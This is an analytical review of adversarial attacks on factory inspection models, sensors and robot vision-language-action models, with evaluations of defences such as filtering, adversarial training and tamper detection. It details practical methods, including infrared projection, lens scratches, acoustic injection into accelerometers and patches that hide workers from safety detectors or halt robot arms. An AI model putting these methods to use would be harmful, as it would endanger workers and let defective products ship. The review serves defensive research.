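In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) ran an experiment with a setup closer to an inspection station than most. They printed patches on ordinary paper and photographed them indoors in a fixed scene with a controllable lamp. The scene contained household objects and a picture of a person, and the patch was meant to stop a detector from finding them. It worked only near its targets and lost its effect about 400 pixels away. It still worked when turned up to 40° about two axes but failed beyond 20° about the third. Dimming the lamp made little difference, but overexposing the image at a fixed exposure time made the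 patch useless. A station that lights parts so brightly that some areas turn pure white would therefore erase both adversarial patterns and scratches in those areas.

Because physical tests are slow and hard to control, *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 physical attacks on 48 detectors in simulation. Simulation can also be inaccurate. When Schack and colleagues changed the colour of the lamp and tried to reproduce the effect digitally, the patch was much more effective in the digital version than in the real photograph.

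### Projected light, imitation wear and scratched lenses

Recent physical attacks are designed to be less conspicuous than a printed patch. Of three examples, one uses infrared light, another uses imitation damage, and the third uses a scratch on the camera. Researchers tested these three on traffic signs or vehicles, but not on industrial parts.

Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, projected patterns onto signs using near-infrared light, which people cannot see but many cameras can. They placed a transparent film printed with small squares in front of an infrared lamp, so that the lamp tinted the sign except where the squares blocked the light. The equipment cost less than US$50. Their black-box attack searches by trial and error, as Square Attack does, and keeps a new arrangement of squares when it moves the model's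 scores in the attacker's favor. Computing one pattern took about four minutes. They allowed for changes of up to 35° in perspective and 20% in lightness, and for misalignment of 5 pixels.

They made ten patterns for each of several goals, such as making a 100 km/h sign read as 30 km/h or a stop sign read as a speed limit. In a basement at about 1,000 lux, every pattern worked. In a car park at similar brightness, 80% to 100% worked, depending on the goal. In video taken from a car driving past at 10 or 30 km/h, the attack succeeded in about 80% to 99% of frames.

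The attack requires a camera without an infrared filter. Many monochrome industrial cameras have none, and at a fixed station the attacker would face few changes in angle and distance. The station's lamp would be a bigger obstacle. In simulations of the speed-limit attack, success fell from 92% at 2,000 lux to 41% at 4,000, because the infrared light added relatively less to a brightly lit sign. Inspection lamps sit close to the part and can be much brighter than that. A filter that passes only the colour of the station's lamp, which some plants already fit to keep out daylight, would probably stop the attack. Stations that inspect in infrared are the most exposed because they cannot filter it out.

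In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) disguised perturbations as cracks, rust and peeling paint. They trained an image generator on 4,529 photographs of damaged and undamaged traffic signs, so that a list of numbers controlled the kind of damage it drew. The attack adjusts those numbers until a classifier misclassifies the sign. Across eight classifiers, it succeeded on an average of 91% of the images in one dataset and 93% in another. When 32 people rated the signs' realism from 1 to 5, the altered signs scored 3.66 and real ones 4.17.

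Those success rates are for digital images. For the physical test, the researchers printed "50" signs, photographed them with a phone, and gave examples of the results but no success rate. Imitation wear would also be a poor disguise in a factory. A crack doesn't change what a road sign means, but an inspection model is meant to find cracks, so imitation wear would mostly get good parts rejected. To get a bad part accepted, the attacker would need marks that make the model overlook a defect, and those marks would give a person checking the part even more reason to reject it.

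*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the perturbation by scratching the camera's lens or its protective cover, leaving the scene unchanged. A scratch scatters bright light into a streak, and a streak beside an object can mislead a model that estimates distance from a single picture. The attacker chooses only the angle and position of two straight scratches, four numbers in all, by testing about a hundred combinations on a simulated camera. The tests use a model similar to the target but don't need that model's gradients. The same scratches then have to work for every later picture.

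In simulations using driving scenes from the nuScenes dataset, scratches made one model place vehicles up to 32% too close and another up to 36% too far away. Randomly placed scratches also shifted the estimates, but by less. He and colleagues then engraved acrylic and glass covers and recorded an approaching car beside a parking lot, with an undamaged camera mounted alongside for comparison. In the strongest case, a car about 20 m away appeared to be about 26 m away. With the car's headlights off at night, the same scratched cover changed the average estimate by only 0.1% for one model and 1.6% for the other, so the effect came from the streak produced by the headlights.

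A scratched lens can also cause errors in a stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing two views. When He and colleagues scratched one lens of a commercial model, it measured a surface 21 m away as about 2 m away. This may matter for robots that use stereo cameras to pick parts out of bins, although they work at much shorter range.

With an ordinary inspection camera, the strength and position of the streaks depend largely on the lighting. Diffuse light, which many stations use to avoid glare, produces only weak streaks. A shiny part under a spotlight would send a glint to nearly the same place in every picture, so an attacker could plan where the streak would fall. But the streak would also appear in pictures of good parts and of any reference part the plant uses to check the camera. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a streak can hide a defect, which is a different task from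 shifting a distance.

### The scenes that MAGIC used

Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *MAGIC*, present a method of the same name for attacking driving systems. They tested it digitally on six street photographs, one from each of six cameras mounted on cars, and physically at a busy bus stop and on a road next to a college. The paper describes no factory, but Amos (2025), in the trade article *Defending Against Adversarial AI Attacks on Machine Vision Systems*, tells manufacturers that MAGIC can fool detectors "in real factory scenes".

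MAGIC uses three agents built on language models to make patches meant to look like abstract art to a person but be reported as a stop sign by a detector. One agent writes a description from which an image generator makes a patch, another decides the patch's position and size in the scene, and the third checks whether it fools the detector and looks natural there. If the patch fails either check, the agents try again. In each of the six photographs, between 79% and 91% of the patches succeeded, averaged over three detectors. Raising the minimum confidence for a detection to count from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered the figure for one photograph from 81% to 59%. The physical results are individual examples, and the detectors' confidence was generally lower in them than in the digital tests.

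In a factory, the same attack would cause a false detection, such as a person in an empty robot cell. Hiding a defect is a different goal, which Xing and colleagues did not test.

Amos also writes that "field tests" show environmental factors cutting patch success rates by up to 64%. The figure almost certainly comes from Schack and colleagues' indoor scene. Under coloured light, the detector scored 0.40 on their accuracy measure with a real patch, but only 0.14 in the digital imitation of the same conditions. The 64% is the gap between those two scores, so it measures how poorly the digital version predicted the real result, not how often patches fail in factories.

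### Sound, light and radio waves

An attacker can also make a sensor report something that isn't happening. The best-studied target is the MEMS accelerometer, a chip that measures movement with a tiny mass on springs. Sound close to the natural frequency of the springs shakes the mass just as real movement would. *Siren Song* (2025), a study of virtual-reality headsets, writes the measured signal as

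ŝ(t) = s(t) + A₀ · A₁ cos(2πFt + φ)

Here s(t) is the true acceleration, F is the frequency of the sound, A₁ is its strength, φ is its phase, and A₀ is the fraction of that strength that reaches the sensor. The second term is the perturbation.

Sampling can turn a fast vibration, which a sensor that measures slow movements might otherwise average away, into a slow or constant false signal. Suppose the sensor takes 1,000 readings a second and the sound vibrates at exactly 5,000 Hz. Every reading then falls at the same point in the wave's cycle, so the sensor reports a constant false acceleration. At 5,001 Hz, the false signal is a slow wave that repeats once a second. A filter before the sampling stage should remove such frequencies, but it does not always remove them completely.

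In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues used sound to control accelerometer readings and made the output trace the letters "WALNUT". IEEE Spectrum's *Smartphone Accelerometers Can Be Fooled by Sound Waves* describes their two methods. Attacking the filtering stage altered readings slightly for several seconds, while attacking the amplifier could control them indefinitely.

It is uncertain how far this applies to factories. *Injected and Delivered* (2018) lists robots, industrial automation units and the stabilisation of heavy machinery among the uses of such sensors, but its experiments were on consumer devices. Some wireless sensors that monitor motors for predictive maintenance also contain MEMS accelerometers. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) reports that sensors differ in which frequencies affect them and along which axes. An attacker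 would therefore want to practise on a sensor of the same model.

The equation also suggests that faking a fault would be easier than hiding one. Extra vibration is enough to make a healthy motor appear to shake. Hiding a failing bearing by adding sound would require a wave with the right strength and phase to cancel the real vibration from moment to moment. The attacker also has only coarse control of one channel, whereas the methods in the previous section choose a value for every reading.

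*Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) notes that gyroscopes, which measure rotation, respond mostly to sound above 20 kHz, which people cannot hear. The same survey reports that MEMS microphones can respond to light as if it were sound, which could matter to plants that use microphones to detect machine faults. Combining several sensors helps, but the 2019 taxonomy describes an experiment where sound and electromagnetic interference together controlled the roll, pitch and yaw calculated from the combined sensors.

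Zimmer and colleagues mention earlier attacks on cameras with modulated light, lasers, ultrasound and electromagnetic interference. Ultrasound can affect cameras with an image stabiliser, which moves the lens or the picture to compensate for movement measured by a gyroscope. If the sound makes the gyroscope register false movement, the stabiliser blurs a picture that would have been sharp. Modulated light works on sensors that read the image row by row, because a lamp that flickers quickly enough leaves bright and dark stripes across the image. Electromagnetic interference disturbs the signals inside the camera or its cable.

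A fixed inspection camera is a poor target for some of these attacks because it doesn't need a stabiliser, and many industrial cameras expose all rows at once, which prevents the stripes. Cameras on mobile robots are more likely to be vulnerable. Blur and stripes are also imprecise ways to change "defective" to "good", though they could easily cause false rejects.

### Robots, vehicles and workers

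Most factory robots repeat programmed movements, and many use a camera only to locate the part, but even that step can be open to attack. According to *AdvGrasp* (2025), Alharthi and Brandão showed that changing one pixel, or placing a small, barely visible sphere in the scene, could mislead a network that judges where a robot should grip an object.

The newest attacks are on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), researchers placed a printed patch, 18 cm square, in the workspace of a ROKAE arm, facing an overhead camera. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a Franka arm was putting a slice of bread in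 a basket when a patch entered the camera's view. The arm moved to a position the attackers had chosen and stayed there until they removed the patch, then stopped again when they put it back. On a production line, an attacker could use this to halt work without touching the robot's controls.

Any strange object in the scene may confuse such a model, so a fair test compares the adversarial patch with a random one. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in simulation in *One Patch, Many Policies*, placing a 25 cm square patch beneath an object the robot had to handle. On the model they used to compute the patch, the success rate fell from 95.5% to 32.5% with the adversarial patch and to 62% with a random pattern. The result is more convincing on a second model, whose internals they did not use, where the success rate fell from 99% to 42% with one version of the patch and only to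 92% with a random pattern. The attacker could also choose which object the robot would mishandle by moving the same patch beneath that object.

The position of the camera also matters. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), an adversarial object lowered success by 16% to 21% when only the cameras on the robot's wrists could see it, and by 12% to 15% when only the top camera could. A wrist camera is close to the part and probably supplies the detail the robot needs for gripping, but it moves constantly, so the attack has to work from more angles.

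There is less evidence on factory vehicles. Driverless carts and forklifts share some components with road cars, including cameras and motion sensors, so false distances and movements could affect them. Many also steer by laser scanner, which a scratched camera lens would not affect. Li, Zheng and colleagues compiled a table of attacks on visual perception, and the datasets named in it contain road scenes, everyday photographs, film and drone footage, and household objects, but no factories.

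Attacks on person detection have a longer history. Thys and colleagues used patches to hide people from a detector in 2019, and in most of the similar attacks that Chattopadhyay and colleagues list, the pattern is on the person, for example on clothing. In a plant, a worker might wear such a pattern to avoid detection, perhaps to reach into a machine without stopping it, or an attacker might supply work clothes that carry it. A patch on a nearby wall or machine guard might also work, since Schack and colleagues' patch did not have to overlap the objects it hid.

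Keeping a person hidden is harder than hiding a scratch, because the camera takes many pictures while the person moves. Suppose a patch succeeds in 90% of frames and the machine stops as soon as it detects a person in any frame. If the frames were independent, the chance of staying hidden through one second of video at 30 frames a second would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Successive frames resemble each other, so the real chance is higher, but the patch must still work in every frame. This stopping rule also makes false alarms easy to cause, because one false detection stops the machine. Designers who require several detections in a row to avoid nuisance stops make it easier to hide a real person.

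## What happened when images from a Philips factory were attacked and defended?

Many tests of inspection models use public benchmark images, but researchers in STAR, an EU project, used photographs of products from the Philips plant in Drachten. They trained small neural networks on the photographs, attacked the networks with standard methods, and then tried to restore their accuracy. On pictures of baby soothers, three attacks each cut accuracy from at least 93% to below 30%. Retraining the network on attacked images was the most effective defense, though the tests probably overstate its effectiveness.

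The STAR project ran from January 2021 to December 2023 with about €6 million from the EU. It had 18 partners, according to Jantina Tammes School's *STAR*. A Philips employee co-wrote two of the project's papers on attacks.

### The station and the intruder

*Towards Robustifying Image Classifiers against the Perils of Adversarial Attacks* (Anastasiou, Karagiorgou and colleagues, 2022) describes the station that checks the logos printed on Philips products. After printing each logo, the printer triggers the inspection system. A lamp and a reflecting box keep the lighting constant, a camera photographs the print, and a convolutional network on an industrial server classifies it. Good products go on to assembly, and the plant discards the rest. Engineers train the network on a second server, using photographs that staff collected by hand, and then copy it to the industrial server.

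The assumed attacker has broken into the camera or one of the two servers. An intruder on either server can copy the model file, but an intruder in the camera gets only pictures and would need a surrogate model. Most attacks in the experiments used the network's own gradients, which fits a break-in at a server better than one at the camera.

### The photographs

The smaller of the two datasets has 592 images of a decorative shaver part, of which 203 are good, 198 have flow lines (streaks in the surface) and 191 have marks. The larger has 3,564 images of printed logos, with 2,700 good prints, 244 double prints and 620 interrupted prints. Anastasiou and colleagues regard both datasets as representative of production, but staff probably set defective pieces aside for the collection, since a mass producer is unlikely to misprint about a quarter of its logos.

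The results are reported as overall accuracy, and 76% of the images show good prints. An attack that made the network classify every misprint as good, without affecting the good prints, would therefore leave accuracy at 76%, even though the station would miss every misprint. The attacks were also untargeted, so making the network classify a double print as an interrupted print counted as a success.

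With 592 images, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, so small differences between defences on the shaver part could be due to chance.

### Ten attacks, some of them barely switched on

Anastasiou and colleagues took ten attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source library. Seven were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Square Attack, two versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack, and a universal perturbation. The other three were the basic iterative method, which is closely related to PGD; NewtonFool, which lowers the model's confidence in its current label step by step; and the spatial transformation attack, which only shifts and rotates the picture.

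Most of the attack budgets were very large. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, PGD could change each one by 0.3, or 77 of the 255 brightness steps. FGSM had a budget of 1.0, enough to turn any black pixel white. Changes of that size can completely cover a faint flow line, which a budget is meant to prevent. Anastasiou and colleagues describe FGSM's effect on the example pictures as slight and PGD's as severe, the reverse of what these budgets suggest. Gradient masking over much of the image would explain this.

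Other attacks had a large perturbation budget but ran for very few iterations. Carlini and Wagner had allowed their attack 10,000 steps for each setting, but here it ran for only five. Square Attack ran for 100 iterations. Anastasiou and colleagues report that the Carlini and Wagner attacks and NewtonFool hardly affected the logo model. The most likely reason is that the attacks stopped too early.

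The paper shows the accuracies as bar charts and discusses them mostly in words. The attacks that use gradients did the most harm on the shaver part, while PGD and the basic iterative method did the most on the logos. The paper also includes a version of the experiment with only two labels, "usual" and "malicious", but it is unclear what that model could have been distinguishing before any attack.

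The researchers also added the perturbations at a point that favored the attacker. They cleaned up the pictures before training, using Otsu's method for the logos. This method finds the brightness threshold that best separates dark pixels from light ones, then turns the picture black and white. By their description, they attacked the pictures after this step. A change of up to 0.3 leaves a black pixel no brighter than 0.3 and a white one no darker than 0.7, so thresholding the picture again would normally remove PGD's perturbation entirely.

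An attacker who has compromised the camera has to alter the image before thresholding, which would erase most small changes but amplify a few. If the threshold is 0.5, raising a pixel from 0.49 to 0.51 turns it from black to white. Such grey pixels lie mostly along the edges of the printed letters, where a double print also shows. Nobody in the project seems to have tried this attack, although it is the one that best matches the station they describe.

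### Four filters

STAR tested four filters, which change the image before it reaches the network. They are meant to remove the perturbation while keeping the defect visible, and the plant can use them without retraining its model.

Feature squeezing rounds each pixel to a smaller number of brightness levels. With b bits per pixel, the new value is

x′ = round((2ᵇ − 1) · x) / (2ᵇ − 1)

At one bit, the filter turns every pixel black or white. Anastasiou and colleagues used eight bits, which gives 256 levels, the same number as an ordinary greyscale image file. At that setting the filter can undo changes of up to half a brightness step but does almost nothing to a change of 77 steps, so its failures here are not evidence that it would fail at lower bit settings.

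JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, most heavily for the fine ones, so faint pixel-to-pixel variation tends to vanish. The researchers set the quality to 50 out of 100.

Spatial smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, here 3 by 3. A single altered pixel disappears because the median comes from its neighbours. The filter also erases a thin defect, such as a straight line one pixel wide, because the line fills only three of the nine pixels in the window. A line two pixels wide fills six and survives. If a part's typical fault is a thin streak, the station can use this filter only if the streak is more than one pixel wide in the image.

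Total-variation filtering throws away most of the picture and rebuilds it. It keeps a random selection of pixels, about 30% in these tests, and looks for the smoothest image z that still agrees with them:

minimise over z: ‖m · (z − x)‖ + λ · TV(z)

The mask m is 1 for the pixels it keeps and 0 for the others. TV(z), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets how strongly to favour smoothness. A perturbation that varies sharply from pixel to pixel has a high total variation, so rebuilding the image tends to remove it. The random selection also makes it harder for an attacker to predict what the network will receive.

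Total-variation filtering did best of the four filters on the logos in the two-label test, and slightly better than the others on the shaver part with three labels. No filter worked against every attack. Anastasiou and colleagues found adversarial training more effective than any filter, although it slightly lowered accuracy on the logos.

However, the comparison favours adversarial training. As the paper describes it, the researchers computed the attacked images on the original network, trained a second network on images of that kind, and then measured how well the second network recognised the attacked images. An intruder with the second network's model file would compute new perturbations from its gradients, and the network's resistance to those could be much lower than the tests showed. The filters had a similar advantage, because no attack took them into account, but they still did worse.

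### The soother test

*Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) reports a later test on the "cherry", the upper part of a baby's soother. A fault there could harm a child, so accepting a faulty part is far more serious than accepting a faulty logo. The researchers used four attacks and this time gave figures.

The undefended network classified between 93% and 98% of the images correctly, depending on the training run. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool each reduced this to below 30%, while NewtonFool reduced it only to 84%. If the network was choosing between two labels, random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the first three attacks were pushing it toward wrong answers rather than just making its answers random.

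Feature squeezing, JPEG compression and spatial smoothing each restored accuracy to 98% against DeepFool, but total-variation filtering failed. All four failed against FGSM and PGD. Rožanec and colleagues concluded that no filter works against every attack and that adversarial training was the most dependable defence.

The recovery against DeepFool is less impressive than it looks because DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, DeepFool would raise the scratched part's score from −2.0 to +0.04, while FGSM with a budget of 2/255 would raise it to +1.9. A filter would have to remove only about 2% of DeepFool's perturbation to get the part rejected again, but about half of FGSM's. An attacker who expected a filter would push the image further past the boundary.

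The success of feature squeezing supports the same conclusion. If the soother test used the eight-bit setting from the earlier experiments, DeepFool must have changed most pixels by less than half a brightness step, and saving the picture as an ordinary image file would also have removed the perturbation. Rožanec and colleagues do not give the settings or the number of images.

They also propose an inspection system in which the model decides the clear cases and sends the doubtful ones to a person. This would be a fairly good defence against DeepFool, whose images are close to the boundary. After DeepFool, the model in the linear example would give the scratched part a 0.51 probability of being good. After FGSM the probability would be 0.87, and depending on where the plant sets its limit, the part might not be sent to a person.

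### Recognising an attacked picture

A plant could also leave the inspection model as it is and check each picture for tampering. Anastasiou and colleagues trained a network, which they call a discriminator, to both inspect the product and detect tampering. For the logos, it chooses among six labels: good, double print and interrupted print, each either attacked or not. It did well on images of the shaver part attacked with PGD, but worse on NewtonFool and the Carlini and Wagner attacks, probably because their perturbations were too faint to detect.

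They trained a separate discriminator for each attack, which plant operators could do only if they knew which attack to expect. They also didn't try to fool the discriminator, although Metzen and colleagues had already fooled a classifier and its detector at the same time.

*Machine Beats Machine* tests simpler detectors on its 1,194 shaver-part images, with PGD as the only attack. The researchers described each picture in three ways: by features from a standard image network, by a count of pixels at each grey level, and by its structural similarity (SSIM) to a plain white picture. SSIM normally compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. A white picture has no contrast or structure, so in each small window the formula reduces to

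SSIM = (2μ + C₁)/(μ² + 1 + C₁) · C₂/(σ² + C₂)

where μ is the average brightness, σ² is its variance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. The second factor makes the score a simple noise meter. On a perfectly even surface it equals 1. With the usual value of C₂, noise of ±0.3 cuts it to 0.01, but noise of ±2/255 cuts it only to 0.94, a drop that the part's own texture could easily hide.

The researchers gave these scores to DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups similar items without a preset number of groups. It found two groups, clean and attacked, with at most one image in the wrong group. K-means, which sorts items into a preset number of groups, separated the images perfectly on all three descriptions. The researchers acknowledge that people can easily see the difference between clean and attacked images, and leave fainter perturbations for later research.

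Two models trained with the correct labels, logistic regression and a set of decision trees called CatBoost, did no better than chance, with a best AUROC of about 0.51. The paper accepts this result as a strength of clustering, but it makes little sense. K-means with two groups assigns each image to the nearer of two centres, which draws a flat boundary between them. Logistic regression draws the same kind of boundary and was trained with the labels. With SSIM, each image is a single number, so one cut-off would be enough.

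The scores are also closer to an AUROC of 0.5 than random guessing would usually produce. If half the images were attacked, guessing on 1,194 images would typically miss 0.5 by about 0.013, but ten of the 18 published scores are within 0.002 of it. A mistake in the labels or the calculation seems much more likely than a real failure to learn. Until someone repeats the experiment, the result is no reason to prefer clustering to a trained detector.

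DBSCAN on the grey-level counts may also have worked better than the paper suggests. The paper counts it as a failure because the algorithm formed one group and set aside about half the images as noise. But this split closely matched the true one, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.90 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all the images of one kind must have been in the group and nearly all of the other kind in the noise. Grey-level counts are therefore enough to detect an attack with perturbations this strong.

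Using either algorithm on a production line would be harder, because attacked pictures would be rare. K-means always returns a preset number of groups, so on a day without an attack it would divide the clean pictures in two. DBSCAN needed at least ten similar pictures to start a group, so it would set a single attacked picture aside as noise, along with pictures taken through smudged lenses and pictures of unusual defects. Someone would then have to tell them apart.

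### From stored images to the plant

In *XAI enhancing cyber defence against adversarial attacks in industrial applications*, Makridis, Theodoropoulos and colleagues (2022) masked parts of each image to leave an attacker less to alter. They chose what to mask using LIME, which hides parts of an image to find out which ones the model relies on. Gradient attacks worked less well on the masked images from their manufacturing dataset than on images prepared with two other methods of explaining a model's decisions. LIME is slow because it runs the model many times for each image, so they also trained a network to predict the masked image directly. However, they attacked the images after masking, whereas an intruder in the camera would alter them before masking and could try to mislead the masking network as well.

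Anastasiou and colleagues say they evaluated their defences "in the context of a real manufacturing environment". The photographs came from a real factory, but the experiments ran on stored files. *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications* (2022), which describes the project's wider design and also uses the Philips logos, notes that the researchers built the components separately and did not deploy them in production. The project's final report, *Periodic Reporting for period 2* on CORDIS, the EU's research database, says STAR technologies were running at three pilot sites by the end of 2023. It describes the work on attacks as "an experimental testbed". None of these documents reports an attack or a defence on a running production line.

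The project also had photographs of car air vents from Iber-Oleff, a Portuguese maker of plastic components, and of toothbrush shafts from Philips. A model inspecting the vents has to check whether a plastic link and the slats that direct the air are present and correctly fitted. Rožanec and colleagues mention both companies in connection with the attacks but give results only for the soothers. The vents would have been a useful comparison, since a missing link is much larger than a flow line and may take a larger perturbation to hide.

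## How vulnerable are other kinds of inspection model?

Detectors that learn only from good parts are very easy to fool. In one set of tests, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps made the detector rate almost every good part as more suspicious than a defective one. The evidence is weaker for models that draw boxes around defects or describe a part in words. The most dramatic results for those models come from an attack that exploits image transparency, which a factory could probably block with a simple check.

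### Comparing a part with remembered good parts

PatchCore, which *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) describes as a reference baseline for industrial anomaly detection, uses a network already trained on everyday pictures, without training it further. Given photographs of good parts, the network turns each small patch into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its texture and shape. PatchCore keeps a representative selection of these features in a memory bank.

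To inspect a new part, PatchCore computes the features of every patch and looks for the most similar patch in the bank. A scratch resembles nothing in the bank, so its distance is large. Apart from a small correction, the largest distance in the picture is the part's anomaly score:

s(x) = maxⱼ minₘ ‖pⱼ(x) − m‖

Here pⱼ(x) stands for the features of patch j, and m runs over the memory bank. The station rejects the part if s(x) is above a threshold τ. The version in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 784 patches. It averages the distances to the nine nearest stored patches, so that one odd entry in the bank affects the score less.

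Suppose the threshold τ is 2.0 and a scratch crosses three patches, with distances of 3.1, 2.7 and 2.4. To get the part accepted, the attacker has to bring all three distances below 2.0 without raising any other patch's distance above it. The gradient gives the pixel changes that move each patch's features towards the nearest stored good patch. The attacker can get a good part rejected by raising just one of the 784 distances above 2.0.

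Anyone can download the standard networks that these detectors use, so the attacker lacks only the memory bank. They could probably build a similar one by buying some good parts and photographing them under similar light.

The memory bank is also an obvious target for poisoning. If a scratched part gets in among the reference parts, its patches count as normal from then on. Averaging over nine neighbours would give some protection, unless the scratch is long enough to supply nine similar patches.

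### PatchGuard

*PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian et al., 2025) attacked PatchCore and nine other detectors with PGD (1,000 steps, ε = 8/255). On MVTec AD, PatchCore's AUROC fell from 0.991 to 0.039. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen defective part scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so after the attack the good part scored higher in about 96% of pairs. The other nine detectors all had AUROCs of 0.14 or lower under attack, including three whose designers had used adversarial training.

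These tests both raise the scores of good parts and lower those of defective parts, which few real attackers would want to do. This makes it hard to estimate from the results how many bad parts would be shipped. Suppose good parts score 1.0, defective parts score 3.0, the threshold is 2.0 and an attack can move any score by 1.2. If the attack changes both kinds, good parts score 2.2 and defective parts 1.8, so AUROC falls to zero. If it changes only the defective parts, they still score 1.8 and all pass, but AUROC stays at 1 because good parts score 1.0. A plant would learn more from the share of defects accepted at its own threshold.

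Ordinary adversarial training does little for these detectors because they have no defective parts to train on. When Nafez and colleagues added it to PatchCore, its AUROC under attack rose only to 0.143. Their own detector, PatchGuard, makes artificial defects instead. It finds a region that probably belongs to the object, distorts a randomly sized and tilted rectangle there, and records which pixels it changed. It then trains a vision transformer, a network that weighs relations between patches, on defect-free pictures, artificial defects and attacked versions of both.

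Training also encourages the transformer to spread its attention across more patches. This raised AUROC on MVTec AD under attack from 0.607 to 0.711, but lowered it on clean images from 0.893 to 0.881. Nafez and colleagues explain mathematically why this helps, but their argument only puts an upper limit on the perturbation an attacker needs. Even if that limit is high, a small perturbation could still work, so the measured improvement is better evidence.

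PatchGuard is far more robust to attack than PatchCore, but much less accurate on clean images. It ranks 11.9% of clean pairs wrongly, about thirteen times PatchCore's 0.9%. Few manufacturers would accept this loss of accuracy for protection against an attack they have never seen.

PatchGuard's robustness looks fairly solid. Nafez and colleagues computed the attacks on the finished model and tried several stronger methods, including a version of AutoAttack. The lowest AUROC on MVTec AD was 0.692. PatchGuard has no separate filter for an attacker to work around, so these white-box attacks are close to adaptive.

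### Learning from four good photographs

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) studies detectors that need only one to eight photographs of good parts. These detectors use DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision network, and work much like PatchCore. A part's score is the average of the largest 1% of its patch distances, about ten of 1,024.

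The gradient is hard to follow in such a detector because the nearest stored patch can change abruptly as the picture changes. Khan and Krawczyk therefore trained a small network to predict each patch's distance, using 50 extra photographs of good parts, and ran PGD through this surrogate for 20 steps. The table gives AUROC for both studies, with a budget of 8/255 throughout. VisA contains 12 types of object and MPDD six types of metal part. The few-shot rows are for detectors given four photographs of good items.

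| Detector | Images | MVTec AD | VisA | MPDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | Clean | 0.991 | 0.951 | 0.913 |
| PatchCore | Attacked | 0.039 | 0.017 | 0.068 |
| PatchGuard | Clean | 0.881 | 0.885 | 0.854 |
| PatchGuard | Attacked | 0.711 | 0.743 | 0.686 |
| Few-shot, no defence | Clean | 0.975 | 0.912 | 0.787 |
| Few-shot, no defence | Attacked | 0.258 | 0.249 | 0.321 |
| Few-shot, defended | Clean | 0.977 | 0.895 | 0.763 |
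| Few-shot, defended | Attacked, ignoring the defence | 0.762 | 0.618 | 0.594 |
| Few-shot, defended | Adaptive attack | 0.671 | 0.625 | 0.554 |

The undefended few-shot detector seems to withstand attack better than PatchCore, but the attack on it ran for 20 steps through a surrogate, while the attack on PatchCore ran for 1,000. The weaker attack may account for the whole difference.

The defence has two parts. PatchShift scores the picture eight times, moving it by up to seven pixels each time, and takes the median score for each patch. This helps because DINOv2 cuts pictures into a fixed grid of patches 14 pixels wide, and a perturbation computed for one position of the grid works less well when the picture moves. FeaturePurifier is a small network trained to turn the features of attacked patches back into clean ones. It contributes most to telling good parts from bad, while PatchShift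 mainly helps to locate the defect. The defence lowers AUROC on clean pictures only slightly, but PatchShift requires about eight times the computation.

Khan and Krawczyk also tried an adaptive attack, which takes the purifier into account and averages its gradients over ten random shifts. On MPDD it reduced the defended detector's performance nearly to chance. On VisA it did slightly less damage than the attack that ignored the defence, although an attacker with more information should be able to do at least as much. A better-tuned adaptive attack would probably lower the detector's scores further.

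More reference photographs improve detection under attack. On MVTec AD, under the attack designed without accounting for the defence, AUROC rose from 0.651 with one reference photograph to 0.826 with eight, which a plant can usually provide.

### Drawing boxes around defects

Researchers usually score box-drawing detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses defects or draws false boxes. In mAP@0.5, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together.

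*Visual security defense for industrial inspection based on computer vision* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, PLOS ONE, 2026) reports tests on perturbed images of four kinds of steel defect. The mAP@0.5 for crazing, a network of fine cracks, fell from 0.81 to 0.72 with a perturbation budget of ε = 0.05, and to 0.59 with ε = 0.20. The score for scratches fell least, from 0.88 to 0.78 at the largest budget.

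If pixels run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.20 is 51 brightness steps, more than six times the budget that defeated PatchCore. The detector lost little performance under such a large change, so the attack was probably weak. The study does not name the method used to make these perturbations. In a separate comparison, FGSM lowered the detector's mAP by 15.2%, and Boundary Attack, which needs access only to the model's outputs, lowered it by 25.3%.

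*An Integrated and Robust Vision System for Internal and External Thread* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector that looks for scratches, breaks and corrosion on screw threads. The detector is a modified version of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors. Shifting the colour balance cut the share of defects it found from 79% to 37%. A greyscale camera would be immune to this shift, and a plant could detect it by checking the colour of a reference tile.

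With high-contrast patches, the detector instead found slightly more of the real defects, 84%, but the share of its boxes that were correct fell from 88% to 75%. Such patches would mostly cause good screws to be scrapped. These results are little evidence of whether a patch optimised to hide a defect would succeed.

Outside inspection, patch attacks are getting harder to defend against. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes repeatedly training a patch against YOLOv10 and then hardening the detector against that patch. The later patches also worked better on other detectors, and adversarial training alone did not provide enough protection. The tests used general object detection, and a defect on a fixed background might be easier or harder to hide.

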